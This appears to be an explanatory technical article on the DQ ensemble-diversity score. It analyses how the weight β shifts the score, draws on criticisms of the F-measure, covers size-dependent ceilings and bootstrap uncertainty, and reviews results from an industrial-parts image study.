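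A tester can therefore compute the score on unlabeled images, provided someone knows which images are ID and which are OOD. An older measure, also called disagreement, needs labels. DESlib, a Python library for combining classifiers, defines it as how often exactly one of two classifiers is right. No member is ever right on the factory's new parts, so this measure would always be zero there, however much the predictions differed.

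Thuy and Benoit took their measure from *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019), which examined why networks that differ only in their random start work so well together. Fort and colleagues measured disagreement as the fraction of test images on which two networks predict different labels. They chose this measure for its simplicity and reported that distances between the probabilities led to "equivalent conclusions". Networks from separate random starts disagreed much more than similarly accurate variants of a single trained network.

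They also divided the disagreement by 1 − a, where a is the accuracy of the network under comparison, because a network that makes more errors has more chances to differ. Under their formula for independent errors, two networks with 98% accuracy on ten classes differ on about 4% of images, while two with 70% accuracy differ on about 50%. Thuy and Benoit left out this division, which requires true labels. It would make no difference on new parts, where accuracy is zero and the divisor is therefore 1. On the ID set, a member with 98% accuracy that differs on 3% of images would get a value of 1.5, and the DQ formula would fail because 1 − IDD would be negative.

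Thuy and Benoit also compared each network with the ensemble's average, rather than with one reference network as Fort and colleagues had done. Their DQ score always penalizes disagreement on familiar images. Fort and colleagues, by contrast, considered such disagreement desirable among equally accurate networks, because averaging cancels errors only if the networks make different ones.

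## Choosing the weight and judging a difference

In the hand calculation above, a small rise in OODD changed the score about nine times as much as an equal fall in IDD. This ratio follows from the formula and determines the effect of a chosen β in practice.

### How far each term moves the score

Write a for 1 − IDD and b for OODD. The weighted score is then

DQ_β = (1 + β²) · ab / (β²a + b)

Its derivatives with respect to the two terms are

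∂DQ_β/∂a = (1 + β²) · b² / (β²a + b)²

∂DQ_β/∂b = (1 + β²) · β²a² / (β²a + b)²

The second divided by the first is β²(a/b)², so a small change in OODD moves the score that many times as far as the same change in IDD. In the hand calculation, a was three times b and β was 1, so the factor was 9.

The factor becomes large when members agree on nearly all familiar images but disagree on few unfamiliar ones. At a = 0.99, b = 0.20 and β = 1, it is about 24. If IDD rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the members disagree on five times as many familiar images, but DQ₁ only falls from 0.333 to 0.330. If OODD instead rises by 0.04, DQ₁ rises from 0.333 to 0.386.

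Lowering β shifts the balance toward IDD by less than Thuy and Benoit's description suggests. They describe β = 0.25 as making ID performance four times as important as OOD performance. At a = 0.99 and b = 0.20, this β divides the factor by 16, to about 1.5, so OODD still counts about 1.5 times as much as IDD. OODD counts w times as much as IDD when β = √w · b/a, so the two count equally when β = b/a, which is about 0.20 here. Making IDD four times as important as OODD means setting w = 0.25, which gives a β of about 0.10 at these values.

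### What β originally meant

The parameter β comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where precision and recall describe the set of documents that a system retrieves. In the textbook *Information retrieval*, C. J. van Rijsbergen wanted a measure for a user who considers recall β times as important as precision. He defined β as the ratio between recall and precision at which the user would accept a small loss in one for an equal gain in the other. The printed text mistakenly gives this ratio as precision over recall, but its own formula gives recall over precision, as does a derivation by the tutorial site Baeldung.

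In the DQ score, 1 − IDD replaces precision and OODD replaces recall. β is the ratio of OODD to 1 − IDD at which a user would accept a small loss in one for an equal gain in the other. For example, a user with β = 4 would accept this trade when OODD is 0.80 and 1 − IDD is 0.20, and a user with β = 0.25 would accept it when they are 0.24 and 0.96. An ensemble with an OODD of 0.20 and a 1 − IDD of 0.99 is below the 0.25 ratio, so a small gain in OODD would still raise its score more than an equal gain in 1 − IDD.

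With β = 2, a small change in OODD changes the score four times as much as an equal change in IDD when OODD equals 1 − IDD. The effect is twice as large only when OODD is √2 times 1 − IDD.

Van Rijsbergen intended the exchange rate to vary. He assumed that a user might give up one unit of precision for a unit of recall but refuse to give up another for the next unit. In the DQ score, this makes the first gains in OODD worth the most. That assumption is questionable in a factory where every unnoticed new part costs the same, because catching the hundredth is worth as much as catching the first. Thuy and Benoit suggest that managers choose β by weighing the cost of a wrong prediction on a new part against the cost of consulting an expert. But β is not a ratio of costs, so setting it to 10 because a wrong prediction costs ten times as much as a consultation would not produce a ten-to-one exchange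 rate.

### Criticism of the F-measure

The DQ score has the same form as the F-measure, so it inherits some of the objections to it. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, rewrite the harmonic mean of precision and recall as a weighted arithmetic mean. The same algebra gives

DQ₁ = q · b + (1 − q) · a, where q = a/(a + b)

The weight q depends on the ensemble being evaluated. OODD gets a weight of 0.83 when a = 0.99 and b = 0.20, but 0.64 when a = 0.90 and b = 0.50. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler. They argue that nobody would call recall twice as important as precision for a neural network but half as important for another kind of model.

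This objection refutes the reading of β as a fixed exchange rate, but it is otherwise weaker than it sounds. The weights vary only when the score is written in its arithmetic form. In the harmonic form, the weights on 1/a and 1/b are the same for every ensemble. Any score with diminishing returns must have a varying exchange rate, so the disagreement is about whether returns should diminish.

The proposed remedies don't transfer well. Hand and Christen would adjust each method's decision threshold until all methods predict the same number of positives, which equalizes the weights, but label disagreement has no threshold to adjust. Christen and colleagues also suggest an arithmetic mean with weights fixed in advance, one half each by default. Applied to the DQ terms, this mean would again give eight identical copies of one network a score of 0.5.

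They also consider the choice of the harmonic mean arbitrary, since the geometric mean has diminishing returns too, and they call the usual argument that the harmonic mean suits rates misleading. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) partially defend the harmonic mean in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* They found that every weighted F-measure satisfies a set of axioms for meaningful rankings of classifiers, while the arithmetic and geometric means of precision and recall do not. Their result covers tables of correct and incorrect predictions for two classes, but the DQ score combines disagreements from two separate test sets, so it would need its own proof.

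Another objection to the F-measure, that very different pairs of values can produce the same score, applies fully to DQ scores. Christen and colleagues give two classifiers with an F-measure of 0.769, one with precision 0.942 and recall 0.650, the other with precision 0.654 and recall 0.933. They therefore advise against ever reporting an F-measure without precision and recall. An ensemble with an IDD of 0.10 and an OODD of 0.50 has the same DQ₁, 0.643, as one with an IDD of 0.50 and an OODD of 0.90, although the second ensemble's members disagree five times as often on familiar images. The same advice therefore suits DQ scores, with IDD and OODD reported alongside them.

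The DQ score also isn't an estimate of any probability. IDD estimates the chance that a random member differs from the ensemble on a random familiar image, but a DQ₁ of 0.64 doesn't mean that anything happens 64% of the time. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn’t measure*, goes further than Christen and colleagues and says that the F-measure "is based on a mistake" and unsuitable in most contexts. The DQ score does avoid one problem with the F-measure, which ignores negative cases that a classifier correctly identifies. Every image in both test sets affects the DQ score.

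Given these objections, Thuy and Benoit's argument that a stated weight is better than a hidden one holds only if readers understand the stated weight. A reader who sees β = 0.25 will probably conclude that familiar images dominate the score, which is false for the ensemble with 0.99 and 0.20. Reporting the factor β²(a/b)² next to β would prevent this misreading.

### When β decides the winner

Take two ensembles, one with more disagreement on both test sets:

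| Ensemble | IDD | OODD | DQ at β = 1 | DQ at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.643 | 0.860 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.617 | 0.917 |

The first wins at β = 1 and loses at β = 0.25. To find where they tie, set their scores equal and solve for β:

β² = (1/a₁ − 1/a₂) / (1/b₂ − 1/b₁)

Here β² is 0.0907/0.2222, or 0.41, so the ensembles tie at β = 0.64 and the first wins at any higher value. The tie point is more informative than either score, because a reader who prefers a different β can see whether it changes the winner. If the formula gives a negative β², one ensemble is better on both terms and wins at every β. In Thuy and Benoit's experiment, the ranking was the same at β = 0.25, 1 and 4.

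Piérard and colleagues use the corresponding ties for precision and recall to find a balanced ranking. At β = 0, entries are ranked by precision. As β increases, the ranking changes at each tie until entries are ranked by recall. They define the balanced β as the value halfway through these changes, and calculate it from the median of β² over all tied pairs. On a medical imaging leaderboard with 16 entries, different values of β produced 44 rankings, and the balanced β was 0.426.

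They also examined 53 videos on which about 60 programs had separated moving objects from the background. The balanced β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79 and was between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 of the videos. When one program had higher precision and another had higher recall, the standard F-measure with β = 1 ranked them the same way as the balanced ranking about 78% of the time on average.

The same calculation would work for DQ scores, and it would show whether DQ₁ ranks a group of ensembles almost entirely by OODD. But it would be a poor way to choose β, because the median depends on which ensembles are in the comparison, and adding a third could reverse the order of the first two. The balanced β also doesn't depend on what the user needs.

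### Ceilings set by members and classes

Even with the right β, scores from ensembles of different sizes may not be comparable. Suppose that every member is certain of its label. The ensemble's averaged probabilities are then the shares of votes, and its label is the one with the most votes. With M members and K classes, at least one label must receive M/K votes, rounded up, so at least that many members agree with the ensemble. Therefore

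OODD ≤ 1 − ⌈M/K⌉/M

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With eight members and five classes, at least two members share the winning label, so OODD cannot exceed 0.75. Even with perfect agreement on familiar images, the highest possible DQ₁ is 2 · 0.75/1.75, or 0.857. Other combinations have these maximum values of DQ₁:

| Classes | 3 members | 4 members | 5 members | 8 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
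| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.857 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.933 | 0.947 |

Adding members does not always raise the ceiling, because eight members choosing among five classes, for example, cannot all choose different labels. The ceiling is lowest for classifiers with two classes, such as one that sorts parts into sound and defective. A DQ₁ of 0.50 would be the highest possible score for three confident members with two classes, but mediocre for ten members with ten classes.

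The ceilings are a guide to what confident networks can reach, but the disagreement can exceed them when members are unsure. Suppose two members give three classes the probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). Their labels are the first and second class, but their average is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so the ensemble's label is the third. Both members differ from the ensemble, so the disagreement is 1, although the ceiling for two confident members is 0.5.

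Ensemble size also affects scores far below the ceiling. Suppose that members agree on every familiar image, but on every unfamiliar one each member picks one of five labels at random and gives it full confidence. With three members, the expected OODD is 0.48, which gives a DQ₁ of 0.65. With eight, it is 0.60, which gives 0.75. The scores differ even though the members behave identically, because each member helps choose the label it is compared with and has more influence on that choice in a small ensemble. Dividing OODD by its ceiling still gives different results, 0.72 for three members and 0.80 for eight.

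Thuy and Benoit's main comparison uses a MIMO ensemble with three members and other ensembles with eight, because these sizes did best on validation data or followed earlier advice. Choosing sizes this way is reasonable for selecting a product, but it makes the DQ scores hard to compare. Their appendix includes four-member versions of all four constructions, which allows one comparison at equal size.

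When a method works only with few members, a tester can compare it with a smaller version of its competitor. An eight-member deep ensemble contains 56 groups of three, and their average DQ score can stand in for that of a three-member deep ensemble because the networks trained independently. Members of a batch or MIMO ensemble share weights during training, so a tester has to retrain these ensembles at the smaller size. Another solution is to measure disagreement between pairs of members. In the random-label example, two members differ 80% of the time whatever the size of the ensemble.

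### How uncertain a score is

A gap of 0.02 between two DQ scores may be due to chance in training or in the choice of test images. Training with a new random seed changes each network's starting weights and the order of its training data, which produces a different ensemble. A new set of test images would also change IDD and OODD. When a = 0.99 and b = 0.20, most of the uncertainty in the score comes from the unfamiliar images. By the derivatives above, an error of 0.01 in OODD then shifts DQ₁ by about 0.014, while the same error in IDD shifts it by less than 0.001.

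The bootstrap, a method that simulates new test sets by redrawing from the existing one, can account for both sources:

1. Train each ensemble several times with new seeds, and store every member's predictions on both test sets. One repetition of an eight-member deep ensemble requires eight new networks.
2. Draw as many ID images as the ID set contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same separately for the OOD set. Use the same drawn images for all methods.
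3. For each method, also draw from its training runs with replacement. Compute the DQ score of each drawn run and average them.
4. Record the difference between the methods' averages.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Using the same images for all methods narrows the interval, because an image that is hard for one ensemble is often hard for the others. As Du (2025) explains in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, the variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 0.010 from the choice of images, and a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.006. With separately drawn images, it would be 0.014.

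Omitting the seeds in step 3 can make noise look like a real effect. In one comparison in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), the effect was 0.0037. Averaging the five seeds first and redrawing only the participants gave an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Redrawing the seeds as well gave an interval from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports no effect.

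With only three to five runs, redrawing them understates their variance, by a third for three runs and a fifth for five. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) avoids this by adding the variances instead:

SE² = V + s_A²/R + s_B²/R

V is the bootstrap variance of the difference when both methods share the drawn test data, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations across each method's runs, and R is the number of runs (three in that paper). If V is 0.006², the standard deviations are 0.010 and 0.008, and each method has five runs, the standard error is 0.0083. The 95% interval then extends about 0.017 to either side, so the interval around a difference of 0.02 would just exclude zero. Runs also differ by chance on individual images, so the sum counts some noise twice and the interval is slightly too wide.

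The bootstrap should resample whatever the tester wants to generalize over. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that treating several test samples from the same speaker as independent makes intervals too narrow. Thuy and Benoit's OOD set has the same structure, since its 3,000 images show only ten parts. If the images were independent, one member's disagreement of 0.20 would have a standard error of about 0.007. But if disagreement varied from part to part with a standard deviation of 0.15, estimating the average disagreement on new parts from these ten would give a standard error of about 0.047. A factory that wants to know how the ensemble will react to new parts should therefore resample whole parts, not single images.

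Studies differ on whether training runs or the test sample add more noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the test sample. In the anomaly-detection results of *TraXion* (2026), the test-set intervals were 1.4 to 6 times as wide as the spread between seeds. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) varied the sources of noise one at a time, with 200 seeds for each, and found that the limited size of the test set explained the variance from data sampling well.

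Seeds may matter more for OODD than for IDD. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, but the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. The networks were therefore almost equally good, and most of the variation came from the finite test set. But when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images, Jordan found large real differences between runs. Jordan measured accuracy, not disagreement, so it is plausible but untested that seeds affect OODD in the same way.

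Having few runs also limits what a significance test can show. Du proposes training two methods with the same three seeds and applying a sign-flip test, which computes how often randomly reversing the signs of the three differences gives an average at least as large. The test never found a significant gain, even where a common t-test on three runs of each method gave a p-value of 0.003. It could not have found one, because three signs have only eight combinations, which makes the smallest possible two-sided p-value 2/8, or 0.25. Du expects the method to detect moderate effects with five or more runs, but the smallest possible p-value with five is 2/32, or 0.0625. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six runs, one more than Thuy and Benoit used.

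Matching the seeds is also less useful than matching the images. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* points out that the same seed can have very different effects on different methods. For example, giving a deep ensemble and a MIMO ensemble the same seed does little to make their runs alike.

Thuy and Benoit plot a DQ score for each member of an ensemble. The spread of these scores shows how uneven the members are, but it is not a confidence interval, because the members all belong to one trained ensemble and are compared with the same averaged prediction on the same images. A batch ensemble with nearly identical members would show almost no spread, even if retraining it with a new seed changed its score considerably.

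## What the score found in the industrial parts study

Thuy and Benoit tried the DQ score in one experiment, which compared a single network with four kinds of ensemble on pictures of industrial parts. The deep and batch ensembles tied for the best score. In another test in the same paper, which is closer to how a factory would use the uncertainty, the batch ensemble did clearly better than the rest, and the MIMO ensemble did about as well as the deep one.

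### Five known parts and ten new ones

The images come from SIP-17, which contains synthetic pictures of 17 parts, rendered from 3D design models with varying camera angles and lighting. Thuy and Benoit trained every model on five parts that belong in truck cabins, including an air gun, a hammer and a hook. Their OOD set contains pictures of ten parts from other workstations: three forks, two gears, two pins, a pinion, a cross and half of a coupling. They left out the pictures of assembled objects because near-identical views of one wheel would have given that wheel too much weight.

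The study used 5,100 training images, 900 validation images and 1,500 test images of the five known parts. It also used 3,000 test images of the ten new parts, 300 of each. All the OOD images are cases of semantic shift.

Thuy and Benoit shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels in grayscale and based every model on LeNet-5, a very small image network with 80,865 parameters. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

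For each kind of model except the deep ensemble, an optimization program tried 20 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the one with the lowest NLL on the validation images. The deep ensemble reused the single network's settings. The tuning used no OOD images, so it did not inflate the OOD results.

Thuy and Benoit also used validation loss to choose the size of two ensembles. They tested four, six and eight members for the snapshot ensemble and chose eight, and tested three and four for MIMO and chose three. They gave the deep and batch ensembles eight members, reasoning that larger ensembles generally do better. They did not use validation loss to choose the batch ensemble's size, although the loss was slightly lower with four members (0.0460) than with eight (0.0494).

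### Accuracy, DQ scores and cost

On the ID test set, the models did as follows. The last column converts the accuracy into a number of images.

| Model | Members | Accuracy (%) | NLL | Errors in 1,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 97.72 ± 0.14 | 0.105 | 34 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 98.53 ± 0.09 | 0.044 | 22 |
| Batch ensemble | 8 | 98.65 ± 0.05 | 0.050 | 20 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 8 | 97.15 ± 0.10 | 0.105 | 43 |
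| MIMO ensemble | 3 | 96.63 ± 0.30 | 0.106 | 51 |

The deep and batch ensembles made fewer errors than the single network, while the snapshot and MIMO ensembles made more. The error counts of the deep and batch ensembles differ by two images, and their error margins overlap.

Thuy and Benoit show the DQ scores only in charts, without printed values. The deep and batch ensembles have the highest DQ₁, MIMO is slightly lower, and the snapshot ensemble is the lowest of the four. The single network has a DQ₁ of zero by construction.

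The charts' scales end near 0.35 for β = 1, 0.8 for β = 0.25 and 0.20 for β = 4, so the best scores are probably close to those values. An ensemble with an IDD of 0.01 and an OODD of 0.20 would score 0.33, 0.80 and 0.21, which fits all three scales. If the best ensembles had roughly this IDD and OODD, a typical member gave the same label as its ensemble on about four out of five pictures of parts that were not in its training data.

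The costs differ far more than the scores. In multiples of the single network, Thuy and Benoit measured:

| Model | Training time | Prediction time | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Batch ensemble | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| MIMO ensemble | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

The batch and MIMO ensembles learn more slowly, so they trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 200, which accounts for most of their extra training time. Thuy and Benoit combine training time, prediction time and memory into one figure, weighted 70%, 20% and 10%. This figure is 3.1 times that of a single network for the snapshot ensemble and 1.7 times for the batch ensemble. Swapping the weights on training and prediction time, as a fast production line might require, would raise the snapshot ensemble's figure to 6.6 times and lower the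 batch ensemble's to 1.5.

### What happened when the models could reject

The paper's other test imitates a factory where a person handles the uncertain cases. Thuy and Benoit pooled the two test sets and had each model accept only the predictions whose total uncertainty was below a threshold. Non-rejected accuracy (NRA) is the share of accepted predictions that are right, which equals one minus the selective risk. If a model accepts everything, its NRA is at most 33%, because two thirds of the images show new parts. Lowering the threshold should raise the NRA.

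| Model | DQ₁ | Non-rejected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch ensemble | joint highest | highest at every threshold |
| Deep ensemble | joint highest | about 65% at strict thresholds |
| MIMO ensemble | slightly lower | close to deep, and above it at strict thresholds |
| Snapshot ensemble | lowest ensemble | below deep at every threshold |
| Single network | zero | about 45% at strict thresholds |

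Both tests rank the same methods at the bottom of the table, but their results differ for the batch ensemble and MIMO. The batch ensemble clearly beats the deep ensemble when the models can reject, but not on DQ₁. MIMO loses to the deep ensemble only on DQ₁.

The deep ensemble's NRA of 65% depends heavily on the mix of images in the test. More than a third of its most certain predictions were wrong, but the test contained twice as many images of new parts as of known ones. At most 35 of every 100 accepted images showed new parts, so a new part was at most 27% as likely to be accepted as a known one. For the single network, the limit is 61%. If a factory saw a new part in one image out of 100, new parts would make up at most about 0.3% of the predictions accepted from the deep ensemble and 0.6% of those from the single network.

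### Why the two tests disagree

Unlike the DQ score, the rejection test uses true labels, so NRA can penalize an ensemble whose members agree on a wrong label for a known part. This had little effect in this experiment because the models made few errors on known parts. MIMO, the least accurate model, made about 51, while all 3,000 of its predictions on new parts were wrong. NRA therefore measured almost entirely whether uncertainty separates new parts from known ones.

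On new parts, MIMO's total uncertainty was most often around 0.85 bits, not far below the deep ensemble's 0.95. Most of MIMO's uncertainty was aleatoric, meaning that its individual members were unsure. Its epistemic uncertainty, which reflects disagreement among members, rose only a little. The rejection test applies its threshold to the total, so MIMO could match the deep ensemble without much disagreement among its members.

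It is odd, then, that MIMO's DQ₁ was nearly as high as the deep ensemble's. This is probably because low-confidence members can predict different labels even when their probabilities are almost the same. Label disagreement would then overstate how different MIMO's members were.

*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) similarly found that, for ordinary ensembles, a score based on disagreement was worse at detecting new kinds of input than the entropy of the averaged prediction. Disagreement did better only when the members were trained to be diverse.

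The batch ensemble's lead is harder to explain, because two fewer errors on known parts cannot produce it. Its uncertainty on new parts was slightly higher than the deep ensemble's, with a most common value of 1.0 bit. Some of its lead may come from Thuy and Benoit applying the same uncertainty threshold to every model, since a model with higher uncertainties then accepts fewer predictions.

NRA ignores how many predictions a model accepts. In an example from the authors' `reject` package, a model accepts 1,000 of 2,000 predictions, and 891 of those are right, so its NRA is 0.891. A model that accepted only 100 and got 89 right would have almost the same NRA but leave 1,900 cases for a person.

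The package can resolve both doubts about the comparison. According to the documentation of `reject`, a user can reject a fixed percentage of predictions instead of setting an absolute threshold, and can choose which type of uncertainty to use. Rejecting the same percentage for every model would show whether the batch ensemble's lead is real. Repeating the test with epistemic uncertainty would show whether MIMO's good result depends on the aleatoric part.

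### A first version with another order

The first version of *Reliable uncertainty with cheaper neural network ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024), posted in March 2024, reported a different result for this comparison than the revised version posted in December. In the first version, only the three forks served as new parts, MIMO had four members and the other ensembles had ten, and the learning rate was fixed instead of tuned. The batch ensemble had the highest DQ₁, closely followed by the deep ensemble, and MIMO had the lowest of the ensembles, below snapshot.

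The reversal of MIMO and snapshot probably has a lot to do with how often MIMO's input slots receive the same image during training instead of different ones, which the user can set. More repetition tends to improve accuracy and make the members more alike. The first version used a repetition probability of 0.8. In the revised experiment, tuning set it to 0.3 for the three-member MIMO and 0.8 for the four-member one, which had the same accuracy as the three-member version but a much worse DQ₁. The OOD set and other settings also changed, so the cause can't be isolated by comparing the two papers. Still, tuning on familiar images alone evidently can change the DQ score a lot.

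Tuning also removed most of the batch ensemble's advantage in accuracy. Its lead over the deep ensemble fell from 0.67 points (98.79% to 98.12%) in the first version to 0.12 points in the revised one. The conclusion changed accordingly, from saying that the batch ensemble outperforms the deep ensemble to saying that it matches it.

These repeated trials give some support to the DQ score. MIMO did worse than snapshot on both the rejection test and DQ₁ in the first version, and better on both in the revised version. The four-member MIMO also did much worse than the three-member one on both. The score seems to reflect large differences in how well the models recognize new parts, but not smaller ones.

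### How much the experiment supports

The best-supported finding is that a batch ensemble trained in less than a quarter of the time a deep ensemble took. On these images, it had about the same accuracy and DQ₁, and it did at least as well in the rejection test. This may not carry over to other data, since Zamyatin and colleagues later found batch ensemble members that hardly differed from one another.

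MIMO's slightly lower DQ₁ is weaker evidence, because a three-member ensemble can't reach as high a score as one with eight. The rejection test suggests that size matters. Thuy and Benoit report that at strict thresholds, the four-member deep ensemble had an NRA 5 to 8 points below that of the eight-member one. MIMO matched the eight-member deep ensemble with three members, so it would have been ahead at similar sizes. The order of the deep and batch ensembles is just as uncertain. In the first version, the batch ensemble, with ten members, had a slightly higher DQ₁ than the deep ensemble, with four.

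The gaps between the models' DQ scores shrank at β = 0.25 and grew at β = 4, but the ranking stayed the same. This is limited support for the score, because the deep and batch ensembles had both lower IDD and higher OODD than MIMO, so no value of β could have put MIMO ahead of them.

The DQ score added little here, because the separate IDD and OODD values were enough to rank the deep and batch ensembles above MIMO. In the first version, the two measures conflicted, since MIMO's members agreed the most on known parts but disagreed the least on new ones. DQ₁ ranked MIMO last in that version, and Thuy and Benoit did not try other values of β.

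These results come from small synthetic images of five classes and a single OOD set. The ten new parts come from the same renderer as the known ones, whereas real photographs would also show dirt, blur and changing backgrounds. Thuy and Benoit propose tests with real images and more classes.

They base their final recommendation on the chart that combines DQ₁ with ID accuracy and cost. MIMO would rank above a single network on DQ₁ alone, but it made 51 errors on known parts, compared with 34 for the single network. They conclude that MIMO has decent diversity but is not accurate enough. The deep and batch ensembles are nearly tied on both DQ₁ and accuracy, so the choice between them depends on cost.

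### Use by other researchers

The score does not appear to have spread beyond its authors' own work. The best-known implementation is their package, reject. In a July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg summarize the most widely used diversity measures, including pairwise disagreement, Cohen's κ (agreement corrected for chance) and the entropy of the members' votes. Each of these describes one set of inputs at a time, so researchers who use them still report familiar and unfamiliar data separately. The survey also covers the Vendi score, a newer measure that estimates how many effectively different members an ensemble has. It could help with comparisons like the one between eight members and three, where the nominal sizes are a poor guide to how much the members differ.

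## When members agree on the wrong answer

The DQ score uses agreement rather than accuracy on the ID test set, and an ensemble's members can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose someone labels every hook in the training images as a hammer, and all members of an ensemble learn to call hooks hammers. On a correctly labeled test set with equal numbers of the five parts, they are unanimously wrong on 20% of the images, even if they make no other errors. A second ensemble learns from correct labels and is 98% accurate, but its members agree slightly less than those of the first.

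| Ensemble | ID accuracy | IDD | OODD | DQ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong training labels | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.571 |
| Correct training labels | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.568 |

The first ensemble makes ten times as many errors but gets the higher score. No choice of β can reverse this, because the first ensemble has the lower IDD and the same OODD. Setting β to 0.25, which is supposed to favor ID performance, widens its lead (0.919 against 0.903). An ensemble whose members were unanimously wrong on every ID image would also score 0.571.

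### What agreement guarantees

IDD does limit how far the ensemble's accuracy can be from that of its members. If a member gives an image the same label as the ensemble, both are right or both are wrong. Their accuracies can therefore differ only because of images on which their labels differ, and the share of those images is the member's disagreement, d_m:

|A − A_m| ≤ d_m

Here A is the ensemble's accuracy and A_m the member's. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so averaging over the members gives

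|A − Ā| ≤ IDD

where Ā is the members' average accuracy. The proof works for any number of classes and any way of choosing the ensemble's label.

The direction of the gap depends on the true labels. In the hand calculation, member 4 labeled image 3 as part A and the ensemble labeled it as part C. If the ensemble and all its members were right about the other three ID images, there are three possibilities:

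| True part in image 3 | Ensemble's accuracy | Members' average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 0.8125 + 0.125 = 0.9375 | +0.0625 |
| A | 0.75 | 0.8125 | −0.0625 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

IDD and DQ₁ are the same in every row.

The bound does not indicate how accurate the ensemble is. An IDD of zero means that the ensemble is exactly as accurate as each of its members, whether that accuracy is 99% or 30%.

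It also means that an ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average unless they disagree. If it is 3 percentage points more accurate, IDD must be at least 0.03. In the industrial parts study, the deep ensemble was 0.8 points more accurate than the single network. Its members are the same kind of network with the same settings, so its IDD was probably at least 0.008. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cut the error rate by 3.5 points with an ensemble of ten networks, so IDD must have been about 0.035 or more.

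This useful disagreement lowers the DQ score, though only slightly. At an OODD of 0.40, raising IDD from 0 to 0.035 lowers DQ₁ from 0.571 to 0.566. But if two ensembles had equal OODD and equally accurate members, the one with no in-distribution disagreement would rank above the one whose disagreement corrected its members' errors, even though the second would be more accurate.

### Diversity as a term of the error

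In ensemble theory, disagreement between members is usually considered an advantage. Suppose two models estimate a part's weight as 3 kg and 5 kg, and the true weight is 6 kg. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The mean estimate, 4 kg, has a squared error of 4. The difference of 1 equals the average squared distance of the two estimates from their mean, whatever the true weight is.

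Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend this identity to a wide range of loss functions. Apart from noise in the data, the ensemble's expected loss is

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias is the loss from a model's typical prediction, and variance reflects how much its predictions change with the training data or random initialization. Diversity is the members' average distance from the ensemble's prediction. Greater diversity lowers the ensemble's loss if bias and variance stay the same.

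In one experiment by Wood and colleagues, small networks were more diverse than larger ones, but the larger networks made a better ensemble because they had lower bias and variance. Low disagreement on familiar images can therefore mean that the members make few errors. The DQ score rightly rewards such an ensemble, but it equally rewards one whose members make the same mistakes.

The equation doesn't apply to error rates, which count each predicted label as right or wrong. Wood and colleagues proved that the difference between the members' average error rate and the ensemble's always depends on the true labels, whatever rule combines the members. In Image 3, the same predictions produced a positive gap, a negative gap and no gap. No formula that uses only predictions, including 1 − IDD, can distinguish these cases.

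A given amount of disagreement also means more when the members make few errors. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, studied majority votes and measured disagreement between pairs of members. They assumed that an ensemble is "competent", which roughly means that images a minority of members get wrong are at least as common as images an equally large majority gets wrong. If L is the members' average error rate, D their pairwise disagreement and K the number of classes, then

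D ≥ reduction in error rate ≥ [2(K − 1) · D − (3K − 4) · L] / K

With five classes, a disagreement rate of 0.03 guarantees that voting lowers the error rate by at least 0.004 if the members' average error rate is 0.02. If the average error rate is 0.20, the same disagreement guarantees no improvement, and voting can lower the error rate by at most 0.03. Theisen and colleagues found that networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly tended to disagree less often than they erred, and that ensembles of them improved less.

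### When disagreement equals error

The best defense of agreement as a substitute for accuracy comes from an experiment with pairs of networks. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of them. But Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement was usually close to the error rate itself. They obtained these averages from networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

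| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the training images | 0.335 | 0.302 |
| Training images | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Training images and random start | 0.336 | 0.348 |

The first two rows are closest to a deep ensemble, whose members all learn from the same images.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. With two classes, A and B, some images are labeled A by a share q of all the networks that a training procedure could produce. The networks are calibrated as a group if a share q of these images show A.

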